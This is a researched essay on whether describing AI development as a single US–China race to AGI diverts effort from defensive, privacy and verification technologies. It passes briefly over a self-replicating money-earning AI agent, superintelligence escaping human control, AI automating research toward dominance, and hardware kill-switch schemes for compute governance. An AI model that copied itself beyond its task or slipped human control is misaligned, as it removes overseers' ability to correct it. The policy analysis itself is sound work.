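# Does treating AI development as a single race change which safety technologies get built?

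## What is claimed, and which technologies does it concern?

Governments and companies that develop artificial intelligence often describe their work as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In this picture there is one finish line, and the side that crosses it first wins something the others cannot easily take back. Critics reply that the picture leaves out which kinds of AI, and which technologies around AI, people should be building. Some also suspect that race talk pulls money and talent away from technologies for defence, for privacy and for checking what AI developers do. This causal claim could be wrong even if the critics are right that the picture is incomplete.

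Vitalik Buterin made one version of the complaint in a post on 9 February 2026. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement) that also runs programs. Anatoly Yakovenko, co-founder of the competing blockchain Solana, had suggested that Buterin "work on AGI". Buterin took this as a compliment but rejected the wording. According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a summary of the post on a personal site, he took the phrase as an invitation to do what "someone else will do anyway two months later", the main difference being who ends up on top. He compared it to saying that Ethereum is "working in finance", which is accurate but leaves out what the project is for. CoinDesk (2026) quoted him as saying that his own view of how civilisation should approach AGI is about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated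 acceleration of the arrow".

This argument depends heavily on the two months. If somebody else would build the same thing almost at once, a developer who steps aside changes very little about what the world gets, and only rank is left to care about. If developers can influence what sort of system arrives, the phrase "work on AGI" obscures the choice of which sort to build. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) had made a similar point about people who defend their work on AGI by asking what would happen if China did it first. Such a person, he wrote, "has already ceded a lot of agency to a superhuman entity", by which he meant the large impersonal forces that people invoke when they call a technology inevitable.

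According to ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026), Buterin sets two conditions for a good outcome. People must keep their freedom and power to act, so neither AI nor a permanent authoritarian order may push them aside. The world must also not blow up, whether through a superintelligence or a more chaotic disaster.

He then offers four directions in place of the one arrow:

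- Tools for private use of AI would let people run models on their own machines, pay for remote ones without revealing who they are from one request to the next, and check a remote server's guarantees for themselves.
- Ethereum would act as an economic layer through which AI programs hire one another, post deposits and settle disputes without a single company running them all.
- Local models would check the code and transactions that people never have time to check, which would make the old cypherpunk ideal of verifying everything practical at last.
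- Language models would relieve the shortage of human attention that has held back prediction markets, quadratic voting and other elaborate ways of making group decisions.

The first and third are about protection, while the second and fourth are more about who holds authority. All four also give Ethereum a role, so Buterin has a stake in the list. But his objection does not depend on Ethereum. Ten days later he criticised a developer who had built an AI agent meant to earn money and copy itself without human help. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports the same view in more general terms, that the task of the era is to choose the direction of exponential progress rather than speed it up further.

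### The framing, the competition and the tools

The single-race framing is the habit of describing AI development as one contest with one finish line that one side will win. Competition is the actual rivalry between companies or states. The two often appear together, but either can occur without the other. Car makers compete hard without expecting one of them to win for good. A government could also believe it is racing a rival that is in fact pursuing something else.

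The technologies that critics worry about, here called protective tools, fall into three kinds. One kind, defensive tools, makes attacks or accidents less harmful. For example, the desktop operating system Qubes runs different tasks in separate compartments, so that a malicious attachment in one does not easily reach bank details in another. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, lists Qubes among improvements that make much better computer security possible. In biology, the EPIWATCH system analyses openly available data for early signs of an epidemic.

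Privacy tools let people use AI or share data without exposing the data. Cursive, an app used at a gathering in Chiang Mai, finds the interests two users have in common while keeping the rest of their information private. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it.

Verification tools let an outsider check what an AI developer or chip owner is doing without having to trust them. The working example is attestation. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that hides its contents from the rest of the machine. The processor signs a statement of which code it has loaded there, and a user's own device checks the signature before sending anything. Attestation narrows the trust required and shifts it to the chip's manufacturer. It also protects privacy, and the three kinds of technology overlap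 in other places too.

Buterin's 2025 essay proposes a much more ambitious device. A trusted chip in industrial AI hardware would let the hardware keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to all devices at once, so the signatories could not exempt a favoured one, and inspectors could check compliance at random. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI began to show signs of catastrophic danger.

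He notes that governments already consider rules for AI hardware, but mostly as export controls, which assume that one's own side can be trusted and the other cannot. He contrasts his scheme with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then in effect force China to accept limits on its machines. Both plans end in limits on hardware, but they would need rather different chips, because Aschenbrenner's has to bind a defeated rival and the other has to bind everyone, including its designers.

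### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The idea behind the complaint predates today's AI industry. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg finds an early case in the school of Mo Zi in Warring States China, whose members spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" and argued for it in *Existential Risks*.

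Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and patchy surveillance. A leaky ban may be the best available option for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. People can still affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore argued that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear ahead of biological weapons.

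The rest of Bostrom's paper complicates using this principle against racing. He counted technologies that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, except when countries "we identify as responsible" develop them, because he saw their lead over potential enemies as a gain in itself. He also wanted superintelligence early, arguing that people will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that having it first would help with other risks, for instance by shortening the gap between destructive nanotechnology and adequate defences. Someone who accepts both points can fully endorse the principle and still want their own side to reach AGI first.

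Nielsen has pointed out several important ambiguities in Bostrom's definition. Bostrom himself noted one of them, which is that how much "we" can influence the pace of technology depends on who "we" are. A post for Convergence Analysis describes how other writers have since extended the concept to intellectual progress in general.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the idea more applicable to the work of funders and regulators. They model their approach on climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies to curb a known harm. They sort technologies by their effect on a particular risk, treating those that increase it as candidates for delaying or halting and those that reduce it as candidates for speeding up. They divide the risk-reducing group into safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. A safety technology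 modifies a risky one, as when carbon capture cuts the emissions of a fossil-fuel plant. A substitute does the same job as a risky technology at lower risk. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing. They find both possible in some cases, and they offer the approach as one way of assessing technologies within a wider system of governance.

Substitutes matter in the AI case because they concern the design of AI itself. In 2025, Buterin said he preferred AI as a tool that people direct to AI as a highly autonomous agent. A count of protective tools would miss a shift from one kind of AI to the other.

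Buterin's programme, d/acc, adds political commitments to the principle. He introduced it in the 2023 essay that Nielsen annotated, where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He wrote that the world "over-indexes on some directions of tech development" and neglects others, and that maximising profit will not correct this by itself. Nielsen thought this sensible, adding that safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply. He also noted that Buterin had not specified what changes to the market would do better.

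By January 2025 Buterin was explaining d/acc by what goes wrong when any part of it is missing. Decentralised acceleration without defence makes attacking easy, and the likely results are catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. Defence under central control makes the central authority itself a danger, and he cites official failures during the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence. Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and is unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing gets ahead. This last point concedes a good deal to people who think in terms of races, since Buterin does not assume that rivalry will disappear once people drop the metaphor.

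Buterin and Bostrom would disagree about what counts as protection. In 2002 Bostrom named surveillance among the technologies with wide potential to reduce risk, since it makes rules easier to enforce, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing it vigorously. Buterin regards surveillance in the hands of a small elite as one of the main dangers of AI. Any finding that the race has held back protective technology will depend in part on whose definition of protection the investigator uses.

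### The claim as a chain of four links

A complaint about direction is not yet a claim that race talk deprives protective tools of resources. Buterin came closer to that claim in January 2025. He observed that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, which gets people thinking about beating rivals ("OUR TEAM must win this critical industry!") when the larger task is to make sure that protective technologies arrive in time. In his account, private ownership produces the team spirit, whereas the claim about the single-race framing is that picturing AI development as one race itself changes what people do. The remedies differ too. Buterin proposed better funding for open projects as public goods, which could help even if nobody changed how they talk.

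Spelled out, the claim about framing has four links:

1. The single-race framing spreads among the people who decide what to build.
2. It changes what funders, firms and researchers choose.
3. Protective tools lose effort that they would otherwise have had.
4. The loss is hard to make up later.

The first link would fail if officials used the race framing mostly in speeches and press releases, while their internal strategy papers and budget requests described many goals and many markets. Counting how often officials say "race" does not settle this, because a speaker can use the word without believing in a single finish line.

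The best evidence against the second link would be organisations that face the same rivals and see the contest differently, but spend in the same way. A government that adopted race language without changing its research priorities would also count. The causation could also run the other way. A firm that has already decided to build the largest possible model has good reason to call the field a race afterwards, in which case the framing would not explain the decision.

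The third link is a claim of crowding out, the economists' term for spending on one thing that reduces effort on another. The opposite, crowding in, is also possible. A firm that fears theft by a rival has a reason to pay for secure hardware, and a state that doubts its rival's promises has a reason to pay for ways to check them. If protective work grew fastest where belief in the race was strongest, and other differences did not explain the pattern, that would be evidence against the third link.

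Much also depends on the measure used. Suppose total spending on AI rises from 100 to 1,000 while the protective share falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Protective spending then rises from 4 to 20, so a defender of the race can cite the fivefold increase while a critic cites the halved share. Neither figure measures whether defences are arriving before the hazards they address, which on Bostrom's reasoning is what we need to know.

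The fourth link would fail if neglected tools caught up quickly once money arrived, before much harm had occurred. AI itself might make that easier. Buterin noted in 2025 that writing software had become much easier within two years, and that AI can help to build other technologies. A more general reason for doubt is what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses at length. According to this conjecture, as long as research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, early choices would affect how people reach those capabilities, but not which ones they eventually obtain.

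Even so, a delay can do permanent damage. Sandberg points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages, and that the reverse order would have spared the New World massive pandemics. Assessing the fourth link therefore means asking both whether a tool eventually appeared and what happened before it did.

The hardest part of the chain to test is what protective technologies "would otherwise have had". Comparing the protective work of 2026 with that of 2016 cannot show what the race framing did, because AI became far more capable in between. More capable models give people more reason to talk about a race, invest in AI of every kind and fear attacks. Race talk and protective spending could therefore rise together without either causing the other. Protective spending could also grow and still be lower than it would have been without the race framing.

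The effect of describing AI development as a single race is the difference between our world and one with the same technology and the same rivals, where people talk about their work differently. A world in which companies and states had stopped competing might well build more protective tools, but comparing ours with it would measure the effect of competition, and a change of vocabulary would not end that competition.

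Nobody can observe the right comparison directly, so researchers have to approximate it. They can run experiments that hold the payoffs fixed and vary the description, compare firms or countries that face similar rivals but describe the rivalry differently, or study older technologies that people gradually stopped seeing as a race although the rivalry continued. All of these methods leave something uncontrolled. Experimental subjects have much less at stake than ministers, and countries that describe AI differently usually also differ in money, talent and industry.

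## Where did the picture of a single AI race come from, and does it fit the facts?

The idea that the United States and China are racing each other in AI took hold in Washington after 2017. That year China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, traces the idea from then to the spring of 2026. The reporter had researched the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the idea's best-known critics, and the article is partly an argument against it. Most of the events it describes are on the public record, but the motives behind them are harder to establish.

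### From a Chinese plan to American policy

In 2017, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* ranking the AI contest with China alongside the space race or above it. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". When Donald Trump signed his first executive order on AI in February 2019, Dai's *Is Trump's AI executive order a Sputnik moment for the US?* reported that industry watchers found it short on detail but took it as a sign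 that Washington now saw China as a strategic competitor.

Companies used the story well before it involved AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Others used the same argument against regulation more generally. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) describes Senate hearings at which witnesses, mostly from industry, cast some alternatives as anti-American. Scale AI, which supplies training data, and the data-analysis firm Palantir pressed for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a deal worth $249 million. The firms clearly had an interest in the story, but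 the Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway because the technology was improving. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Arms Race 2.0*, calls the story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that the United States was underprepared. The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration broadly restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China.

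According to The Cairo Review, these controls combined compute governance, the belief that governments can steer AI development by restricting the hardware it needs, with the search for "choke points", technologies that a rival depends on and cannot easily replace. People who worked on AI safety had at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 they narrowed their focus to China. Bostrom had used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" when asking how open or closed development might put one developer far ahead, but officials in Washington came to use it about countries.

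ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls. Some senior officials then came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. This is the full single-race framing, and officials seem to have believed it in private as well as used it in speeches. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to the subject of China. Officials about to leave office have a motive to justify their record to journalists, but private conversations are still better evidence of what they believed than slogans.

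In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. He soon started a hedge fund of the same name, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. In October, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a term he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the necessary chips, then use their lead to draw other countries, eventually including their adversaries, into an order led by democracies. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI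 Race*).

### Two meanings of winning

The second Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what counts as winning. A January 2025 order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. Its opening claim, quoted in Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), is that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". According to the plan, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and benefit economically and militarily, which could be true even if nobody ever built AGI.

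Several officials doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes everything from chips to finished software. In the same month as the Action Plan, Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that made spreading American AI worldwide official policy.

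These two meanings of the race call for opposite policies on chips. If the first country to reach AGI takes everything, each advanced chip that China buys makes an American defeat more likely. If the winner is the country whose technology everyone uses, refusing to sell only helps a competitor, so Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the first contest to building nuclear weapons and the second to securing oil.

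In practice, the administration switched between the two. It banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and later allowed the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues read the H200 decision as a sign that the United States was not racing consistently. On Sacks's definition, however, selling chips abroad is how a country races. Phenomenal World (2025) gives a commercial reason for the shift, saying that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the hardware controls and were looking abroad.

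The older language survived alongside the new. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that combines federal data, computers and robotic laboratories for research. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that his order called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Yet the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) refers to ensuring that the country "continues to dominate globally", which describes keeping a position rather than reaching a finish line. Three months later Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" without saying what the prize was.

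On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves the legal definition the same. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Trump had used the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The only consultation cited in the order was a poll of his Truth Social followers, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

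Trump signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" on the day he announced a voluntary safety commitment by technology companies, and the order presents improving capabilities as "a new era of Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in (via Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Aschenbrenner treated superintelligence as the prize of the race, but in official American usage the word now covers everything the law already counted as AI, including systems nobody would call superhuman. A government that firmly believed superintelligence was the finish line would have little reason to apply the word to the whole field before reaching it.

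### The case that the race is real

The motives of people who describe AI development as a race do not settle whether the race exists, since people can profit from telling a true story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the strongest version of the race story, as its holders see it, under the name "dominance doctrine".

The doctrine rests on the expectation that AI systems will eventually do most AI research. Human researchers would then no longer limit the pace, and AI might also ease shortages of computing power, for instance by designing better chips. The leader would use its better systems to speed up its research further, until nobody could catch up. It would then apply the same research capacity to weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and missile defences good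 enough to undo nuclear deterrence. With these it could stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive. The argument depends on the winner keeping control of what it has built, so people who expect superintelligence to escape human control reject it.

If all the steps hold, AI development has a finish line at the point where AI takes over the research. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that such a change will come at some stage and give the leader a lasting global advantage, but he disputes the claim that two countries are racing towards it now.

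Military planners have reasons to hurry even if the AI race has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson quote Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He also argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, where an AI's aims do not quite match its users'.

Political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a less familiar argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments know that a transformative technology is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another state that cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. Between 1945 and 1962, this kind of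 uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI makes the problem worse because progress sits in code, data and private computing clusters, which nobody can count the way they count missiles. Moving through this period faster would leave less time for miscalculation. Once AGI arrived, governments could also use it to simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or a sanction.

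Kreps states her assumptions openly. She assumes that governments and leading companies can observe one another's progress through published test results or the size of training runs, and that states would voluntarily share standards for simulations. She admits that a state that opened up while its rival kept secrets could lose out. She also places full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress since he wrote has been closer to his pace than to hers. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure might itself reduce the chance of the transparency her conclusion depends on.

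Her argument is sometimes useful to people who want to race, but it gives little support to the single-race framing. She wants governments to treat AGI as infrastructure they hold in common, and she objects that people now present the race as a contest for a secret weapon that the winner will own.

### The case that it is a fiction

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson begin with the Action Plan's comparison to the space race. That race had a clear end, when somebody planted a flag on the Moon. Military AI capabilities keep accumulating, and one side could win permanently only by conquering the other, destroying its capacity for AI research and then monitoring it, or threatening it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson think policymakers who want such a victory should defend that goal in public instead of talking about speed.

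They also argue that knowledge leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up may speed up its followers too. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese firms used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

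Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute these leads to factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that nobody can pick up from a published paper. The distinction is fair, but AI runs on chips from those same machines. A lead in hardware might therefore last even if a lead in models does not, and Arbel and Tokson suggest that any sustainable American advantage would lie in chip design, chip-making, data centres and power.

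They answer the self-improvement argument by saying that returns to research usually diminish, and that hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks. How much a four-month lead matters depends on this point. Suppose that AI has taken over AI research, that capability doubles every four months, and that a rival reaches the same stage four months after the leader. The leader stays twice as capable for as long as both keep doubling. If capability doubles every month, the same delay leaves the leader sixteen times as capable. The ratio keeps growing only if each doubling comes faster than the last, and if returns diminish instead, the gap closes. So Arbel and Tokson's evidence against the race, that rivals catch up within months, is compatible with Aschenbrenner's fear that months could decide it. The dispute is about the speed of a process that has barely started. Rendall and colleagues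 think its early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He calls the story a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could come true if China felt compelled to respond.

Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a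 widely useful tool more than a rival mind. Stronger evidence than the wording is that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require.

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, however, have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. *Transformer* plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised, including from its stock market flotation, with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since Alibaba can pay for AI out of its own revenue, but American spending is clearly much larger. Chinese scientists also disagree more about the route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks that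 it must be able to act in the physical world.

China's reasons for holding back are uncertain. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that relying entirely on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, China's emphasis on adoption may partly result from American export controls, which officials justified by citing the race. Its leaders might then choose differently if they had plenty of chips, so their current restraint is weak evidence of what they would do without the controls.

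The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March, mentions AGI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". Rendall and colleagues judged in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they also cite a 2025 NBC News report that Chinese discussion of it had begun. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks about AI in the spring, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Zhang (2026), writing before a planned leaders' summit in May, expected the most important bargaining to be over chips, AI models, supply chains and standards. By September, TechSpot was reporting a proposal for the two countries to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. These subjects are those of a broad rivalry over trade and security, and only some of them have much to do with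 who builds AGI first. The talks do not rule out a race, however, since Washington and Moscow negotiated throughout their own race.

### Which contest is actually under way?

The contest among American companies looks most like a race to AGI. Brundage's paper in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes a field in which a handful of US firms lead and watch one another closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies that once held finished models back for many months now give outside testers days or weeks, which Brundage attributes partly to competition and partly to more mature testing. These firms would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. DeepSeek and its Chinese peers are in the same contest, usually following closely with less money and fewer chips.

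Even this contest lacks some features of a race. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month, and that many customers switch between models for cost or convenience. No firm has yet turned a better model into a lasting monopoly. Firms may believe there is a finish line and spend accordingly, but they are rewarded much like competitors in other industries.

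The rivalry between the United States and China consists of several contests. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes a rivalry that has widened from invention to infrastructure, where China is well placed to put new technology to use on a large scale, at home and in poorer countries. The United States is pressing other governments to choose a side, but many would rather deal with both. A country could fall behind in frontier models and still do well in factories or exports, which fits poorly with the picture of a single race.

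Several overlapping contests therefore fit the evidence better than a single race, and ordinary competition adequately describes much of the commercial market. The important exception is automated AI research. If its gains begin to compound quickly, the leading companies and states could be in a single race. Until then, the first step in the critics' argument is only partly supported. Race language has spread through both American parties and much of the industry, but the belief in one finish line that one side will cross was strongest among Biden's senior officials and in some of the AI companies. Many of the people now making American policy do not seem to share that belief.

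## How could a way of describing AI change what gets built?

Officials who call AI development a race can change what other people build, even if they do not believe there is a finish line. A laboratory head who hears that the country is in a race has a reason to use the word in the next grant application, and the ministry that pays the grant may later ask what the laboratory has done to win. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other, have followed processes like this for decades, mostly outside AI. Their cases suggest several ways that language can affect what laboratories build.

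In every case, people may have adopted the description after making the decision. A case is more convincing if the description changed before the spending did, or if two organisations with the same rival described their task differently and then built different things. Records of the decision are the best evidence, especially if they show that people rejected a workable alternative because it did not fit the description.

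### Promises that become requirements

Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people turn promises into requirements. Somebody claims that a technology could do something valuable, researchers repeat the claim to get funding, and funders repeat it to justify their spending. Once a research programme exists, the claim becomes a target with deadlines and reviews, and researchers who had to argue for doing the work now have to explain any lack of progress. If a rival may be pursuing the same target, holding back looks like losing, and the promise becomes even harder to question. Van Lente saw this happen inside the chemical company AKZO, where expectations about a project set its research agenda and also protected it.

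He later worked with Arie Rip on a larger example, published in 1998 as *The Rise of Membrane Technology*. A membrane here is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. People use membranes to take salt out of seawater, clean the blood of kidney patients and separate gases. Van Lente and Rip argued that "membrane technology" began largely as a label associated with a bright industrial future, and that funding programmes and a recognisable community of specialists came later and turned it into an established field.

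That order of events is some evidence that the label had an effect. But desalination membranes had worked in the laboratory since about 1960, so companies would probably have paid for much of the research whatever it was called. The case is decent evidence that a label can gather scattered work into one programme and make its members answerable for results, but much weaker evidence that it changes which technologies people end up with.

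The label "AGI" has worked in the same way. The term dates from 1997, when it distinguished general systems from the rule-based expert systems of the time, and companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s. The AI Now Institute calls it "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so large and vague takes priority over everything else by default. Its example is Eric Schmidt's reply to worries about the energy that data centres use. Schmidt argued that people are too badly organised to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AGI solve it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly turned AGI into a specific requirement, defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, with no condition about safety.

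Protective tools have to compete with this promise. Brown and Michael (2003) observed in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promise matters most before a product reaches the market, when its practical value is unproven and it still needs investors' money. *Competing expectations*, a thesis on the hydrogen car, adds that funders choose among immature options by how well they expect each to perform in the end. Fully homomorphic encryption is still far slower than ordinary computing, so its supporters have to seek funding based on what it will become. If race talk attaches an enormous prize to larger models and none to encryption, funders can pass over encryption even when both are improving at the same rate.

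A promise can also attract money because it is a good forecast. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It takes this as a sign that the industry's promises had run ahead of the science. Models have since improved so much that investors seem to have judged those methods' potential better than many of the researchers did. Much of the money might therefore have gone to large models without any talk of a race.

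Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) noted in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that people close to a line of research are often more aware of its uncertainties than people further away. This fits the Washington officials who took up the race story, but it fits the AI companies badly, since the heads of the leading laboratories have been among the most confident forecasters.

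Van Lente also studied the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster had developed an analogue system and in 1986 tried to make it the world standard. European governments and manufacturers refused and funded their own analogue system. In 1990 an American company proposed an all-digital system, and in 1993 Europe gave up its analogue one. Treating television as a race with Japan seems to have led Europe to develop a rival version of the Japanese design when digital was the better option. But the European manufacturers wanted protection from Japanese imports anyway, so the race story may only have helped them get it.

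### National pictures of what a technology is for

Promises like these circulate among specialists and their funders, but a whole country can also share a picture of what a technology is for. Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for such pictures in *Containing the Atom*, which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The term refers roughly to the form of national life that people expect a technological project to bring about.

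The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of nuclear power, a technology that might run out of control, so its task was containment. In South Korea, the dominant idea was "atoms for development". The military ruler Park Chung Hee put the general idea into the 1972 constitution, which called for promoting science and technology to serve the national economy. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these different views explain why the two countries responded so differently to the Three Mile Island accident, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement.

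The difference showed up in accident liability law. In 1975 South Korea capped a nuclear operator's liability at 3 billion won, then about $6.2 million. It raised the cap to 6 billion won in 1987 and to 50 billion in 2001, still around $40 million. The corresponding American total was $10 billion. A lower cap gives an operator less financial reason to invest in protective technology, because the operator would pay less of the cost of an accident.

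The comparison is better evidence than a single case because it covers one technology in two countries, but it leaves many other differences uncontrolled. South Korea was much poorer, under military rule for much of the period, and dependent on imported reactors and foreign loans. Its politics also changed. In 1988, after a public controversy over two planned reactors, the science ministry invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to review their safety. The government later offered $300 million, plus an annual fee, to whichever region would accept a waste site. Public pressure in a newly democratic country may explain these steps better than any change in the national picture.

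American reactor makers also supplied much of South Korea's equipment, so the two countries' reactors differed less than their laws did. If the national pictures of nuclear power had an effect, it was mainly on the protections around the reactors: who paid for accidents, who could object, and how the state responded. For AI, that would suggest that race talk affects liability, auditing and public oversight more than the design of the models.

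In the United States, the Department of Energy planned an underground repository for waste from weapons production without having to placate civilian populations, and it opened in New Mexico in March 1999. The planned civilian repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada remained controversial. But Yucca Mountain was meant for spent reactor fuel, which is far more radioactive, and this alone could account for much of the difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a defence label lets a project skip scrutiny.

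### Direction inside an arms race

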